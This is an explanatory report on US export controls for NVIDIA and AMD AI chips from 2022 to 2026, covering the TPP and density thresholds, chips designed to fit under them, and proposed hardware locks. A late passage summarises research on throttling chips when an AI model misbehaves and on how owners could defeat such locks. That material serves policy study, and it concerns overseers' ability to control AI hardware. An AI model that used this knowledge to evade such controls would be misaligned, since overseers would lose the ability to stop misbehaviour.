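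The full training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or a little under two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so its results can't show how much time the slower links still added. If they had made the run a quarter longer, the extra time would have been only about 560,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. This excludes engineers' time, but much of what the engineers built would save time on H100s too.

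### For and against the link test

Training a large model requires many chips to work together, so BIS had a sound technical reason to look at the links between them. Lam called the A800's slower links a clear downgrade for a data center that uses thousands of chips together. Faster links could also speed up a finished model. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated that a system whose experts exchange data through network cards at 50 gigabytes per second can produce a token every 14.76 milliseconds at best, or about 67 per second. With 72 chips joined by links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the time falls to 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. They stress that these are theoretical limits.

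A link test also exempts products that few people would use to train large models. The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, exceeds the 4,800 threshold for computing performance but has no fast links to other cards, so the October 2022 rule did not restrict it. BIS wanted to restrict key technologies without unduly disturbing ordinary trade, and a threshold on computing performance alone would have caught some gaming cards.

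*Wafer Wars*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), argued that the link test was easy to get around because a maker could lower a chip's link speed slightly and keep "near identical performance in actual AI applications". It gave no measurements, and the H800's cut from 900 to 400 GB/s was more than slight. The claim is clearly right for jobs that fit on one chip. For large training runs, DeepSeek's experience suggests that a buyer could get close to full performance, but only after a lot of difficult engineering. *Wafer Wars* also estimated that NVIDIA had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China.

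The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, also criticized the timing, describing the H800 as a slightly modified H100 that stayed on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. BIS had brought in the 2022 rule quickly, partly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Those buyers still had about that long to buy H800s, which were nearly as good as H100s.

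IFP argued that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips, so it did not conclude that controls were pointless. It quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. His remark also shows why the $1.1 million in the estimate above is a poor measure of the harm, since a company that can't buy more chips to make up for slow links loses time instead.

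IFP also thought that DeepSeek's cluster probably broke the supercomputer rule. Its 2,048 chips would have reached about 123 petaflops at the H100's full 64-bit speed, above the limit of 100, so NVIDIA's reduction of 64-bit speed may have kept the cluster under that limit. The chips' ordinary units also total about 123 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, but the limit there is 200. IFP's view therefore depends on a higher count of 32-bit speed, perhaps one that includes the tensor cores.

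The link test was also weak because most large training runs use many servers, and NVIDIA's cut slowed only the traffic inside each one. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips filled 256 servers, and traffic between servers went through network cards, which would have been no faster with H100s. The cut would have slowed DeepSeek's training more if the company had relied on tensor parallelism, which is usually worth doing only over fast links.

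None of this means that NVIDIA broke the rule. According to DigiTimes, NVIDIA was telling investors in August 2023 that the A800 and H800 were "not subject to the license requirements". Nobody in the government had publicly disputed that. One commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that replaced the link test, that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

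BIS said there that it had studied the first year of the controls, using public reporting, comments and information from the intelligence community, and had learned that certain chips outside the entry could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. BIS named no chips and gave no figures in that passage, but the A800 and H800 fit the description better than any others on the market. As the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, the new rule dropped link speed as a criterion. It relied on computing power and its density instead. In a securities filing that October, NVIDIA listed the A800 and the H800 among the chips that would now need a licence.

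The licence requirement applied only to new exports, so DeepSeek kept its H800s. It published the results of training on them in December 2024, more than a year after NVIDIA had to stop selling the chip freely to China.

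## October 2023 to 2026: total performance, performance density and the chips built to fit

The rule that ended licence-free sales of the A800 and H800 took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS set limits on a chip's computing power and its computing power per square millimetre of silicon. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers a new chip, the H20, that was just under both limits. It used the H100's die, GH100, with nearly half of the core blocks switched off.

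### Why the link test went

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave general reasons for rewriting ECCN 3A090 but did not explain why it dropped link speed. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", but the revised entry has no such parameter. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. A transfer rate does remain in another entry, 3A991, which covers less capable chips and carries much lighter restrictions.

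The H800 is probably why the export-control entry changed in October 2023. NVIDIA had kept the chip outside the old entry by slowing its chip-to-chip links, which makes no difference under the new one.

Exporters had also complained that they couldn't tell how to count operations. BIS considered writing a guide, then worked with a committee of industry advisers on a simpler formula, which became TPP.

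### The new limits

BIS kept 4,800 as the main threshold for each chip. It also added a second measure, performance density, to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres.

The A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If a maker split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and the three together would match an A100. But each die would also be a third of the size, so the density would still be 6.04. That is just above 5.92, the density at which BIS applies its strictest treatment to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Four equal chips would fall outside the entry, because each would have a TPP of 1,248 and the entry covers only chips with a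 TPP of at least 1,600.

For data-center chips, the limits were:

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| b | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

A chip exactly on a lower limit is covered, and one exactly on an upper limit falls into the stricter group. Exporters of chips in the "b" group could use an exception that gave BIS 25 days to review the sale. BIS could still require a licence, depending on the type of chip, the quantity and the buyer.

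BIS set looser rules for chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The entry does not cover such a chip if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or more, the chip is covered but is eligible for the notice procedure.

### Which silicon counts

The area in the formula includes every logic die made with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Leading factories have used them for about a decade.

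On 29 December 2023, BIS answered some of exporters' remaining questions, including whether to leave out SRAM, the fast memory cells that take up much of a processor. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), exporters should count the whole "nonseparable" logic die, including SRAM. If a package holds several small logic dies, each one that uses non-planar transistors counts. If logic dies are stacked, every level counts. The stacks of fast memory beside the logic do not count.

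A switched-off core block is also part of a nonseparable die, so on a plain reading its area counts too. But BIS did not mention switched-off units in the 2023 entry, its technical notes or the December answers, so exporters have to infer how to treat them from wording written for other purposes.

The wording is less clear about computing power than about area. TPP covers "all processing units on the integrated circuit" at their highest theoretical rate, so someone could argue that a disabled unit counts because it is still on the circuit. But the notes also base the rate on the manufacturer's claims, which describe the product as sold.

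When BIS removed the link test, it also removed the words "programmable to have", which had covered links that a buyer could speed up. It added no similar wording to the computing test, so a maker who used a driver to limit a chip's arithmetic speed had no explicit warning that BIS might rate the chip by the performance it could reach.

### Working out the H20

The H20's margins are small enough that each input matters. NVIDIA rates the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 8-bit rate, 296 trillion, gives the same result. These figures do not include the doubling for sparsity. If they did, the true TPP would be 1,184, and NVIDIA would have kept the chip to about half the limit for no obvious reason.

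The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* places the H20 in NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose data-center die, GH100, has an area of 814 square millimetres. Dividing the H20's total performance of 2,368 by that area gives a performance density of 2.9.

The chip needed both a low TPP and a low performance density. At a TPP of 2,400, its density would have had to be below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic. The machines that print chips can't make a die much larger than 858 square millimetres, so no single die can meet that limit. Below a TPP of 2,400, the density has to stay under 3.2. At the H20's TPP, that requires more than 740 square millimetres, and GH100 is comfortably larger.

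NVIDIA could not have got the same result with a small, cheap die. At the H100's density of about 19, a die with a TPP of 2,368 would measure roughly 120 square millimetres, and the factory could cut several hundred of them from a wafer. Its density would put it in the strictest group unless NVIDIA added idle silicon with about five times the die's own area. With GH100, NVIDIA could instead switch off silicon that was already there. BIS introduced the density limit to catch small, efficient chips, but it also favoured large chips with most of their capacity disabled.

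The outcome depends on combining the performance of the enabled parts with the area of the whole die. Counting the same parts on both sides of the division would have covered the H20 either way:

| What counts | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled performance, whole die | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not covered |
| Enabled performance, enabled share of the die | 2,368 | 441 | 5.4 | Covered by "b" |
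| Performance and area of the whole die | about 17,500 | 814 | 21.5 | Covered by "a" |

The middle row uses the share of core blocks in use, 78 out of 144, and treats the die as if it held only core blocks. A more careful count, subtracting only the area of the 66 disabled blocks, would still bring the chip up to a density of 3.2 if core blocks take up at least a fifth of the die, as they surely do on a graphics processor. Under either count, NVIDIA could have sent BIS a notice and hoped for no objection, but under the method in the last row it would have needed a licence.

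One argument for BIS's approach is that outsiders can measure a die more easily than they can determine how much of it works. An exporter who had to subtract disabled blocks would also have to decide how to treat spare cache, unused memory controllers and the wiring between them. Another argument is that the large die is expensive. A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, and each H20 uses as much factory capacity as an H100. At the invented flaw rate used earlier, well over 99 percent of GH100 dies were good enough for the H100, so NVIDIA would have made almost all its H20s from dies it could have sold as H100s.

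### Counting transistors instead

In the October 2023 rule, BIS used a measure of the silicon itself for one purpose, to give contract chip factories a warning sign. Factories were to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory as probably needing a licence, whatever the customer claimed about its speed. The H20 has 80 billion transistors and stacked memory, so it matched the warning sign but stayed outside the entry. The rules allow this because a warning sign only obliges the factory to investigate.

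By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided that this was not enough. It explained that designers could misstate a chip's performance and that a factory could not easily check, even with the design file. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors also met the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a modest die from one company and have another package it into a product that exceeded the thresholds.

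BIS responded by relying more on things a manufacturer can verify, such as the production process and the number of transistors. Factories and packaging companies now had to presume that certain advanced logic chips fell under 3A090 unless they could show otherwise, for instance because the designer was on an approved list. This presumption started from what was physically on the die, but TPP and density still decided whether the finished product needed a licence. In November 2026 BIS tightened the presumption again for designers based in China and certain other countries, who can no longer rebut it unless BIS has approved or authorised them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

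### Slower core blocks

Disabled core blocks are only part of the reason the H20 is slower than the H100. The H20 has 78 blocks in use, 59 percent of the H100's 132, but its TPP is about 15 percent of the H100's.

(The H100's TPP is about 15,800 on NVIDIA's final specification, slightly below the preliminary 16,000. One press account gave half that figure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) supports the higher one, because it equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.)

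If the H20's 78 remaining blocks ran as fast as the H100's, its TPP would be about 9,300. Its actual TPP is a quarter of that, so each block does AI arithmetic at about a quarter of the normal rate. NVIDIA has not explained how it did this. Each core block on GH100 contains four tensor cores, and switching off three of them would produce the right number, as would letting all four start a calculation only one cycle in every four. Running the clock four times slower would also fit, but it would slow everything else the chip does, which NVIDIA had no reason to accept.

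NVIDIA could have reached the same TPP by leaving about 20 core blocks at full speed and turning off the rest. Keeping 78 slow blocks was better for buyers because each block also has ordinary arithmetic units and its own fast memory, and more blocks can take in data from the main memory at once. None of this adds to a TPP based on the tensor cores.

It isn't clear whether the limits are fuses or changeable settings. When NVIDIA lost the right to sell the H20 freely in 2025, it wrote off billions of dollars, mainly for unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy. If it could have restored those chips to full speed, it could have sold them elsewhere as something close to an H100. The write-off therefore suggests that the limits are permanent, though another explanation is that reworking and testing finished chips might have cost too much.

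### Memory and running models

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350. NVIDIA fitted it with six memory stacks instead of five, so the H20 uses part of the die that is disabled in the H100, even though it is the weaker product. It also has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The 2023 limits did not cover memory capacity, memory bandwidth or link speed.

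Memory speed matters most when a trained model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 57 tokens per second. On an H100, the limit is about 48 tokens per second.

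The arithmetic takes far less time. Each parameter needs one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so a token takes 140 billion operations. At 296 trillion operations per second, the H20 could do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens every second. When serving one user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
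| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |
| Most tokens per second for all users | 14,100 | 2,100 |

The last row applies when many people use the model at once. The chip can read each parameter once and use it for every user's next token, so memory stops being the bottleneck. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300. In practice, the chip also has to read data about each conversation, which takes up memory bandwidth and narrows the gap between the two chips.

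The H100 is faster at processing long questions, because a chip can process all the tokens of a question together and is then limited by its arithmetic speed. In this example, the H100 would need about 0.7 seconds to process 10,000 tokens of input, and the H20 about 4.7. Training also depends mostly on arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them, especially when each user wanted a fast reply.

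BIS wrote the 2023 rule mainly with training in mind. A year later, AI companies were releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and running models took a growing share of their computing. This made the H20 more useful, although its hardware had not changed.

### Two ways to make a gaming card fit

The new rule also applied to NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, whose TPP of about 5,300 put it in 3A090 even though it was not a data-center product. NVIDIA could have used the notice procedure, but BIS allowed only one buyer and one end user per notice, and no distributors, so the procedure was unworkable for a card sold in shops.

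NVIDIA made the RTX 4090 D for China, with 114 core blocks in use instead of 128. Its TPP is about 4,700. Its density is around 7.7, far above the strictest limit for data-center chips, but the density limit doesn't apply to a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800. The 4090 D therefore needs no licence under this entry, even though it has about twice the H20's TPP. It has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast links to other cards, so it is much less suitable for large models than the H20.

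For the next generation, NVIDIA kept all 170 of the RTX 5090's core blocks in the RTX 5090 D but slowed the AI arithmetic. It advertises 2,375 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 5090 D, compared with 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. The TPP depends on what kind of operations these are. They are almost certainly 4-bit operations with the doubling for sparsity, so the undoubled rate is about 1,188 trillion and the TPP is 1,188 × 4, or about 4,750. If they were ordinary 8-bit operations, the TPP would be 19,000, and the card would have needed a notice or a licence.

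| | Core blocks | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 128 | 5,300 |
| RTX 4090 D | 114 | 4,700 |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 6,700 |
| RTX 5090 D | 170 | 4,750 |

The 5090 D's AI speed is 29 percent lower than the 5090's (2,375 versus 3,352). One press report called it a 70 percent cut, probably because 2,375 is about 70 percent of 3,352.

Turning off core blocks slows games along with everything else, whereas the newer method slows only the AI arithmetic and has little effect on people who mainly play games. Under McAfee's theory, a seller should choose this second kind of damage.

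The 5090 D's limit on AI arithmetic may be worse for a regulator. All the chip's core blocks work at full speed on other tasks, so the circuits for faster AI arithmetic are probably intact. NVIDIA has not published how it slows them. If it uses firmware, an owner who got round the lock would raise the TPP from 4,750 to 6,700, well past the export threshold. The lifting of NVIDIA's mining limit is a precedent, and BIS's rule has no wording that covers the removal of such a limit.

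### The H20 loses its exemption

In April 2025 the US government wrote to NVIDIA, as it had in August 2022, to say that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government had in effect brought back the link test and added a memory test, without changing the published thresholds. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) puts NVIDIA's resulting charge at $5.5 billion.

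The letter was quick and covered the features that made the H20 useful, but it was also unpredictable. NVIDIA had designed the chip to meet the published thresholds and had sold it for more than a year before the government objected to something those thresholds did not measure, which gives a company in that position less reason to trust the next set.

The government later agreed to license the H20 on unusual terms. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang agreed to give the government 15 percent of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China.

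### The B30A: half a flagship

NVIDIA next proposed the B30A for China. It has one large die, while the flagship of the same Blackwell generation joins two in one package. The B30A therefore has about half the flagship's computing power, which is still many times the H20's and far above the 4,800 threshold.

The B30A has one die where the flagship has two, so the cut doesn't depend on a lock that a firmware update or stolen key could undo. In that respect it is the firmest limit NVIDIA has offered. But a buyer can connect two B30As and get about the same total computing power as the flagship. Removing a die also leaves performance density unchanged, because computing power and area both halve.

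The White House told other federal agencies in November 2025 that NVIDIA could not sell the B30A in China, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which relayed a report by The Information. NVIDIA had already given samples to several customers there. According to the same report, buyers could train large language models on the chip if they arranged enough of them in clusters, and NVIDIA was changing the design in the hope of getting approval.

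### January 2026: full chips, limited numbers

Two months later the government opened the way for sales of the H200, a chip that NVIDIA had not weakened. The H200 uses the same die as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Its TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse such sales to buyers in China and Macau. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

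BIS named two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above an existing product, as it set the 2022 limits just below the A100.

The memory limit covers every kind of main memory, inside the package or outside it. BIS requires makers to count memory traffic as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so they can't leave it out of both. But BIS set no limit on link bandwidth, which makers only have to report. A designer could in theory move some memory behind a link to keep the official memory figure low, though BIS can still refuse the application.

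The exporter must also show that the exports will not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its US sales. BIS's introduction to the rule applies this limit to shipments of the product, while the regulation itself applies it to aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips.

A limit on units and a limit on TPP allow the same number of sales when the chips are identical. If NVIDIA has shipped a million H200s to American users, it can apply to sell up to 500,000 to China under either limit. If it sold China a version with half the speed, a limit on units would still allow 500,000, but a limit on TPP would allow a million.

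The regulation probably rules out that second case. It identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory size and peak power, and limits exports to half of American sales of the same product. A slowed-down chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. For three years, US rules gave NVIDIA a reason to design special chips for China, but this one favours the standard product.

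Before export, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, and confirm that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the application. The test replaces reliance on a manufacturer's brochure with a measurement, but only of enabled performance. A lab that runs a chip with its limits in force will record the limited speed, and BIS did not require labs to look for settings that someone could change later. This matters little for an unmodified H200, which is already sold at its advertised speed.

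The testing requirement also means chips made abroad must pass through the United States, where the government can easily collect its share. The Indian Express describes that share as a 25 percent tariff, and RTTNews describes it as 25 percent of the revenue.

Sales were slow to begin, and early in 2026 NVIDIA had approval for only small numbers of H200s. In the quarter that ended on 25 October it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that NVIDIA was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The government had never approved a Blackwell chip.

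BIS issued another rule that week, aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips remotely in other countries. Greenberg Traurig notes that the rule left the technical parameters for individual chips unchanged. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density would therefore still fall outside 3A090, but NVIDIA needs a licence for the H20 itself because of the government's letter of April 2025.

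## 2024 to 2026: proposals to use chip locks to enforce rules

BIS's thresholds decide which chips a company may export without a licence. Once a chip is abroad, officials usually can't tell who has it, and they have no way to slow it down. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the case of a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips, put them in a data center there for inspectors to see, and then sent them on to China. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

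Chipmakers already knew how to control a product after selling it. Intel sold server processors with features that stayed off until the customer loaded a token, and HP had planned to let governments turn on its encryption units the same way. A maker that can hold back a feature until the buyer pays can also hold one back until the buyer shows that it is following a rule. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that enforces such a rule or verifies compliance with it.

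In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities. It added that "such items could then be exempted from these ECCNs", meaning 3A090 and the related entry for computers. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, responded by proposing to exempt chips that carried such a mechanism. They examined licences that a chip uses up as it works and limits on how many chips a buyer can link together.

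An exemption would give chipmakers a reason to build the locks, because they could sell to customers whom BIS would otherwise refuse. It would also require new wording in 3A090, because a chip with an expiring licence runs at full speed while the licence lasts and so has the same TPP as an unlocked chip.

### A licence that runs out

The best-developed idea is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a signed licence that expires. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is a little under eight days of continuous running at 1.5 billion cycles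 per second.

When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence and checks that it is for this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature is genuine. If all four checks pass, the firmware records the licence number, adds the allowance to a counter and lets the chip run normally. The counter falls with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence, and it will not compute without one.

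The chip never has to be online, because the owner can fetch a licence on another machine. The regulator can also stop a chip without reaching it. If an inspector finds that a buyer's chips are missing, the regulator issues no more licences for them.

Petrie's design needs firmware whose signature the chip checks, protection against loading older versions, and some memory that the owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes the first two, and the second implies at least a little of the third. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He thinks the firmware would probably be simpler to build than NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because it doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of work. He based these estimates on public documents and didn't build or test the firmware.

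The hard part is recording which licences the chip has used. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, since burning a fuse is permanent, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one per licence and should last five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days. With only 20 spare fuses, each licence has to cover three months, and a regulator who wanted to halt the chip in an emergency could have to wait that long for the licence to run out. Restarts use up more fuses, because in the simple design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence and has to burn a fuse for the next one.

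In his alternative, which needs no record, the chip produces a request containing a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs a reply valid only for that request. The owner then depends on the regulator to answer after every power cut.

### Limits on linking

A second group of proposals would leave each chip at full speed but restrict how many can work together, which CNAS calls bandwidth bottlenecking. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy memo from rebuilding.tech, pairs this with selling chips in fixed sets. Chips would exchange data at full speed within a set, but data leaving the set would travel over a low-bandwidth connection. The 2022 link test was much less targeted, since the H800's links were slow even between two chips in the same server.

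An invented example shows why this could separate training from other uses. Suppose several sets are training one model with 70 billion parameters, and after each step every set sends the others one byte per parameter, or 70 gigabytes. Over network cards like DeepSeek's, at 50 gigabytes per second, that takes 1.4 seconds. If a lock held the traffic to 0.1 gigabytes per second, it would take 700 seconds, or nearly twelve minutes, for every step. A set answering questions for 1,000 people, at 50 tokens per second each and four bytes per token, sends out only about 0.0002 gigabytes per second, so the lock would not slow it down.

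The limit has to cover every route off the chip, including the ordinary connection to the server, because that connection carried DeepSeek's traffic between servers. It also relies on training needing constant exchanges. If the sets in the example compared results only once every 500 steps, the same lock would add an average of 1.4 seconds per step. Methods for training over slow connections already exist, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts them among the main threats to any control based on computing power.

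Choosing the size of the set is harder still, because it has to be large enough to run big models, some of which no longer fit on one server, but too small to train them. CNAS therefore wants the exporter to be able to change the limits after the sale. A chipmaker probably could not build such a lock soon. The rebuilding.tech memo warns that some of the mechanisms it proposes may need years of research before they are secure.

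### Thousands of off-switches

In the firmware version of offline licensing, a single check protects the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, placed among the arithmetic units. Each block would do a simple job the chip needs, such as routing data left or right, and would stop when its own allowance ran out.

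A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers up. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into the die by the masks. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licence's allowance and counts down as it works. The block generates a new number for each licence, so old licences don't work. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, about 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number would match an old one would be roughly one in 10^25.

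Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A chipmaker would have to design the blocks into a new chip and could not add them to chips it has already sold. Petrie estimates the size of the blocks but reports no prototype.

The argument for using so many blocks is that an attacker must defeat most of them, one by one, without damaging the circuits beside them. If the attacker must defeat 5,000 blocks and succeeds with each 99.9 percent of the time (an invented figure), the chance of ending up with a working chip is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. At 99.99 percent per block, the chance rises to 61 percent, so the protection depends heavily on how reliable the attacker can become.

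Redundancy does not protect against a mistake that all the blocks share, such as a logical flaw copied into 10,000 licence checks. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one die, some using different cryptography and some using none. Petrie also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key leaks, but a key built into the masks is the same on every die made with them. The maker would need different masks for different batches, or several keys on each die.

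Ansari compares this design with two others. One puts a single guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and routes all data through it. This is easier to protect physically, but the whole design depends on one part, and nobody has published how much the routing would reduce speed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on this approach, proposes that regulators be able to change the rules without new hardware and that any tampering leave the device unusable. The other option uses counters that are already on the die. RAND pointed out that the H100 counts its own operations and the traffic on its links, so a maker could add a ceiling set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest design and the weakest, because the counters were meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

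He puts on-chip metering in his "requires R&D" category, which covers plausible ideas that have no working prototype. He also cites an estimate that chipmakers would need eighteen months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. On that schedule, a programme begun in 2026 would take effect between 2032 and 2034.

### Slowing AI work by degrees

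All of these locks either stop a chip or leave it alone. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to slow a running chip by chosen amounts, and to slow AI work much more than other work. The proposal is meant for cases where an AI model misbehaves on hardware it has been allowed to use. Someone who suspected this could slow the chip and investigate without shutting off every program on it.

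They chose to restrict memory on the die instead of arithmetic. A language model reads its prompt in one phase and writes its answer in another, and the phases strain different parts of the memory system. Using a simulator set up to behave like an A100, Ma and Forzani cut each resource to an eighth, or made it eight times slower, and measured how much speed was lost:

| Limit | Loss when reading the prompt | Loss when writing the answer | Added storage (flip-flops) |
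|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer wait for the shared cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer replies from the shared cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer ports to each core block's own memory | 63% | 17% | none |

A flip-flop is a circuit that holds one bit. All four limits together would need about 26,000 of them, or something like a hundred-thousandth of the transistors on a modern AI chip. A limit switches on in a single cycle, and the slowdown when reading prompts settled within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. (The paper gives the longest of these as about 50 milliseconds on an A100. At the clock speed it states, the figure should be about 57 microseconds.)

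Six other programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, slowed much less. The one clear exception was a physics simulation that relies on the core blocks' own memory. Switching off whole core blocks instead slowed nearly everything. NVIDIA had faced the same choice with its gaming cards for China and moved from cutting core blocks to slowing only the AI arithmetic.

The results come from a simulator, and Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip. That assumption is reasonable if the opponent is software, but it excludes a hostile owner with a laboratory. They also leave open what should trigger the slowdown. It could be a detector on the chip, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably, or a signed command from outside, which a disconnected chip would never receive. The four limits also pose a problem for export regulators, because none of them affects the arithmetic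 units, so a chip slowed by 80 percent would have the same TPP as before.

### Permanent limits and renewable ones

Governments change their thresholds often. US officials raised the limit for computers from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 28,000 in 2000, and BIS tightened the rules for AI chips a year after introducing them. A limit suits a moving threshold only if somebody can move the limit too:

| What happens | Limit in fuses | Limit in signed firmware | Expiring licence |
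|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises | The chip stays slow | The maker can issue faster firmware | The regulator can allow more |
| The threshold falls | The chip stays as sold | The owner can refuse the update | The chip stops unless the owner accepts the new terms |
| A signing key leaks | No effect | The holder of the key can lift the limit | The holder of the key can issue licences |
| The issuer closes down | No effect | The limit stays | The chip stops |

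DeepSeek could go on using its H800s after the export rules changed in November 2023. If the chips had had a renewable lock that needed a new licence every month, the US government could have stopped them from working before the end of that year. A renewable lock might also have let NVIDIA sell its leftover H20s in other countries.

Chinese companies would have understood this as well. A buyer who knows that a foreign government can switch off its data center will pay less for the chips or buy others. Each thing that makes a lock renewable (a key, an update channel, a counter) can also be attacked. Petrie notes that a single faulty version of the firmware, once signed, would keep working on any chip that hasn't moved to a later one. NVIDIA's mining limit first failed in much the same way.

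Expiring licences are a partial remedy for security flaws. CNAS points out that they force owners to keep their chips up to date, which lets the maker repair flaws remotely. But an owner who has already used a flaw to bypass the licence check no longer needs a licence and has no reason to install the repair.

### An owner who can open the chip

The people who unlocked processors and graphics cards after 2000 were mostly hobbyists trying to save fifty dollars or miners hoping to earn a few dollars a day, and they wanted methods that didn't damage the hardware. A state-backed buyer has the engineers and money to open the chip package, and enough chips to risk destroying some. According to CNAS, commercial locks are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

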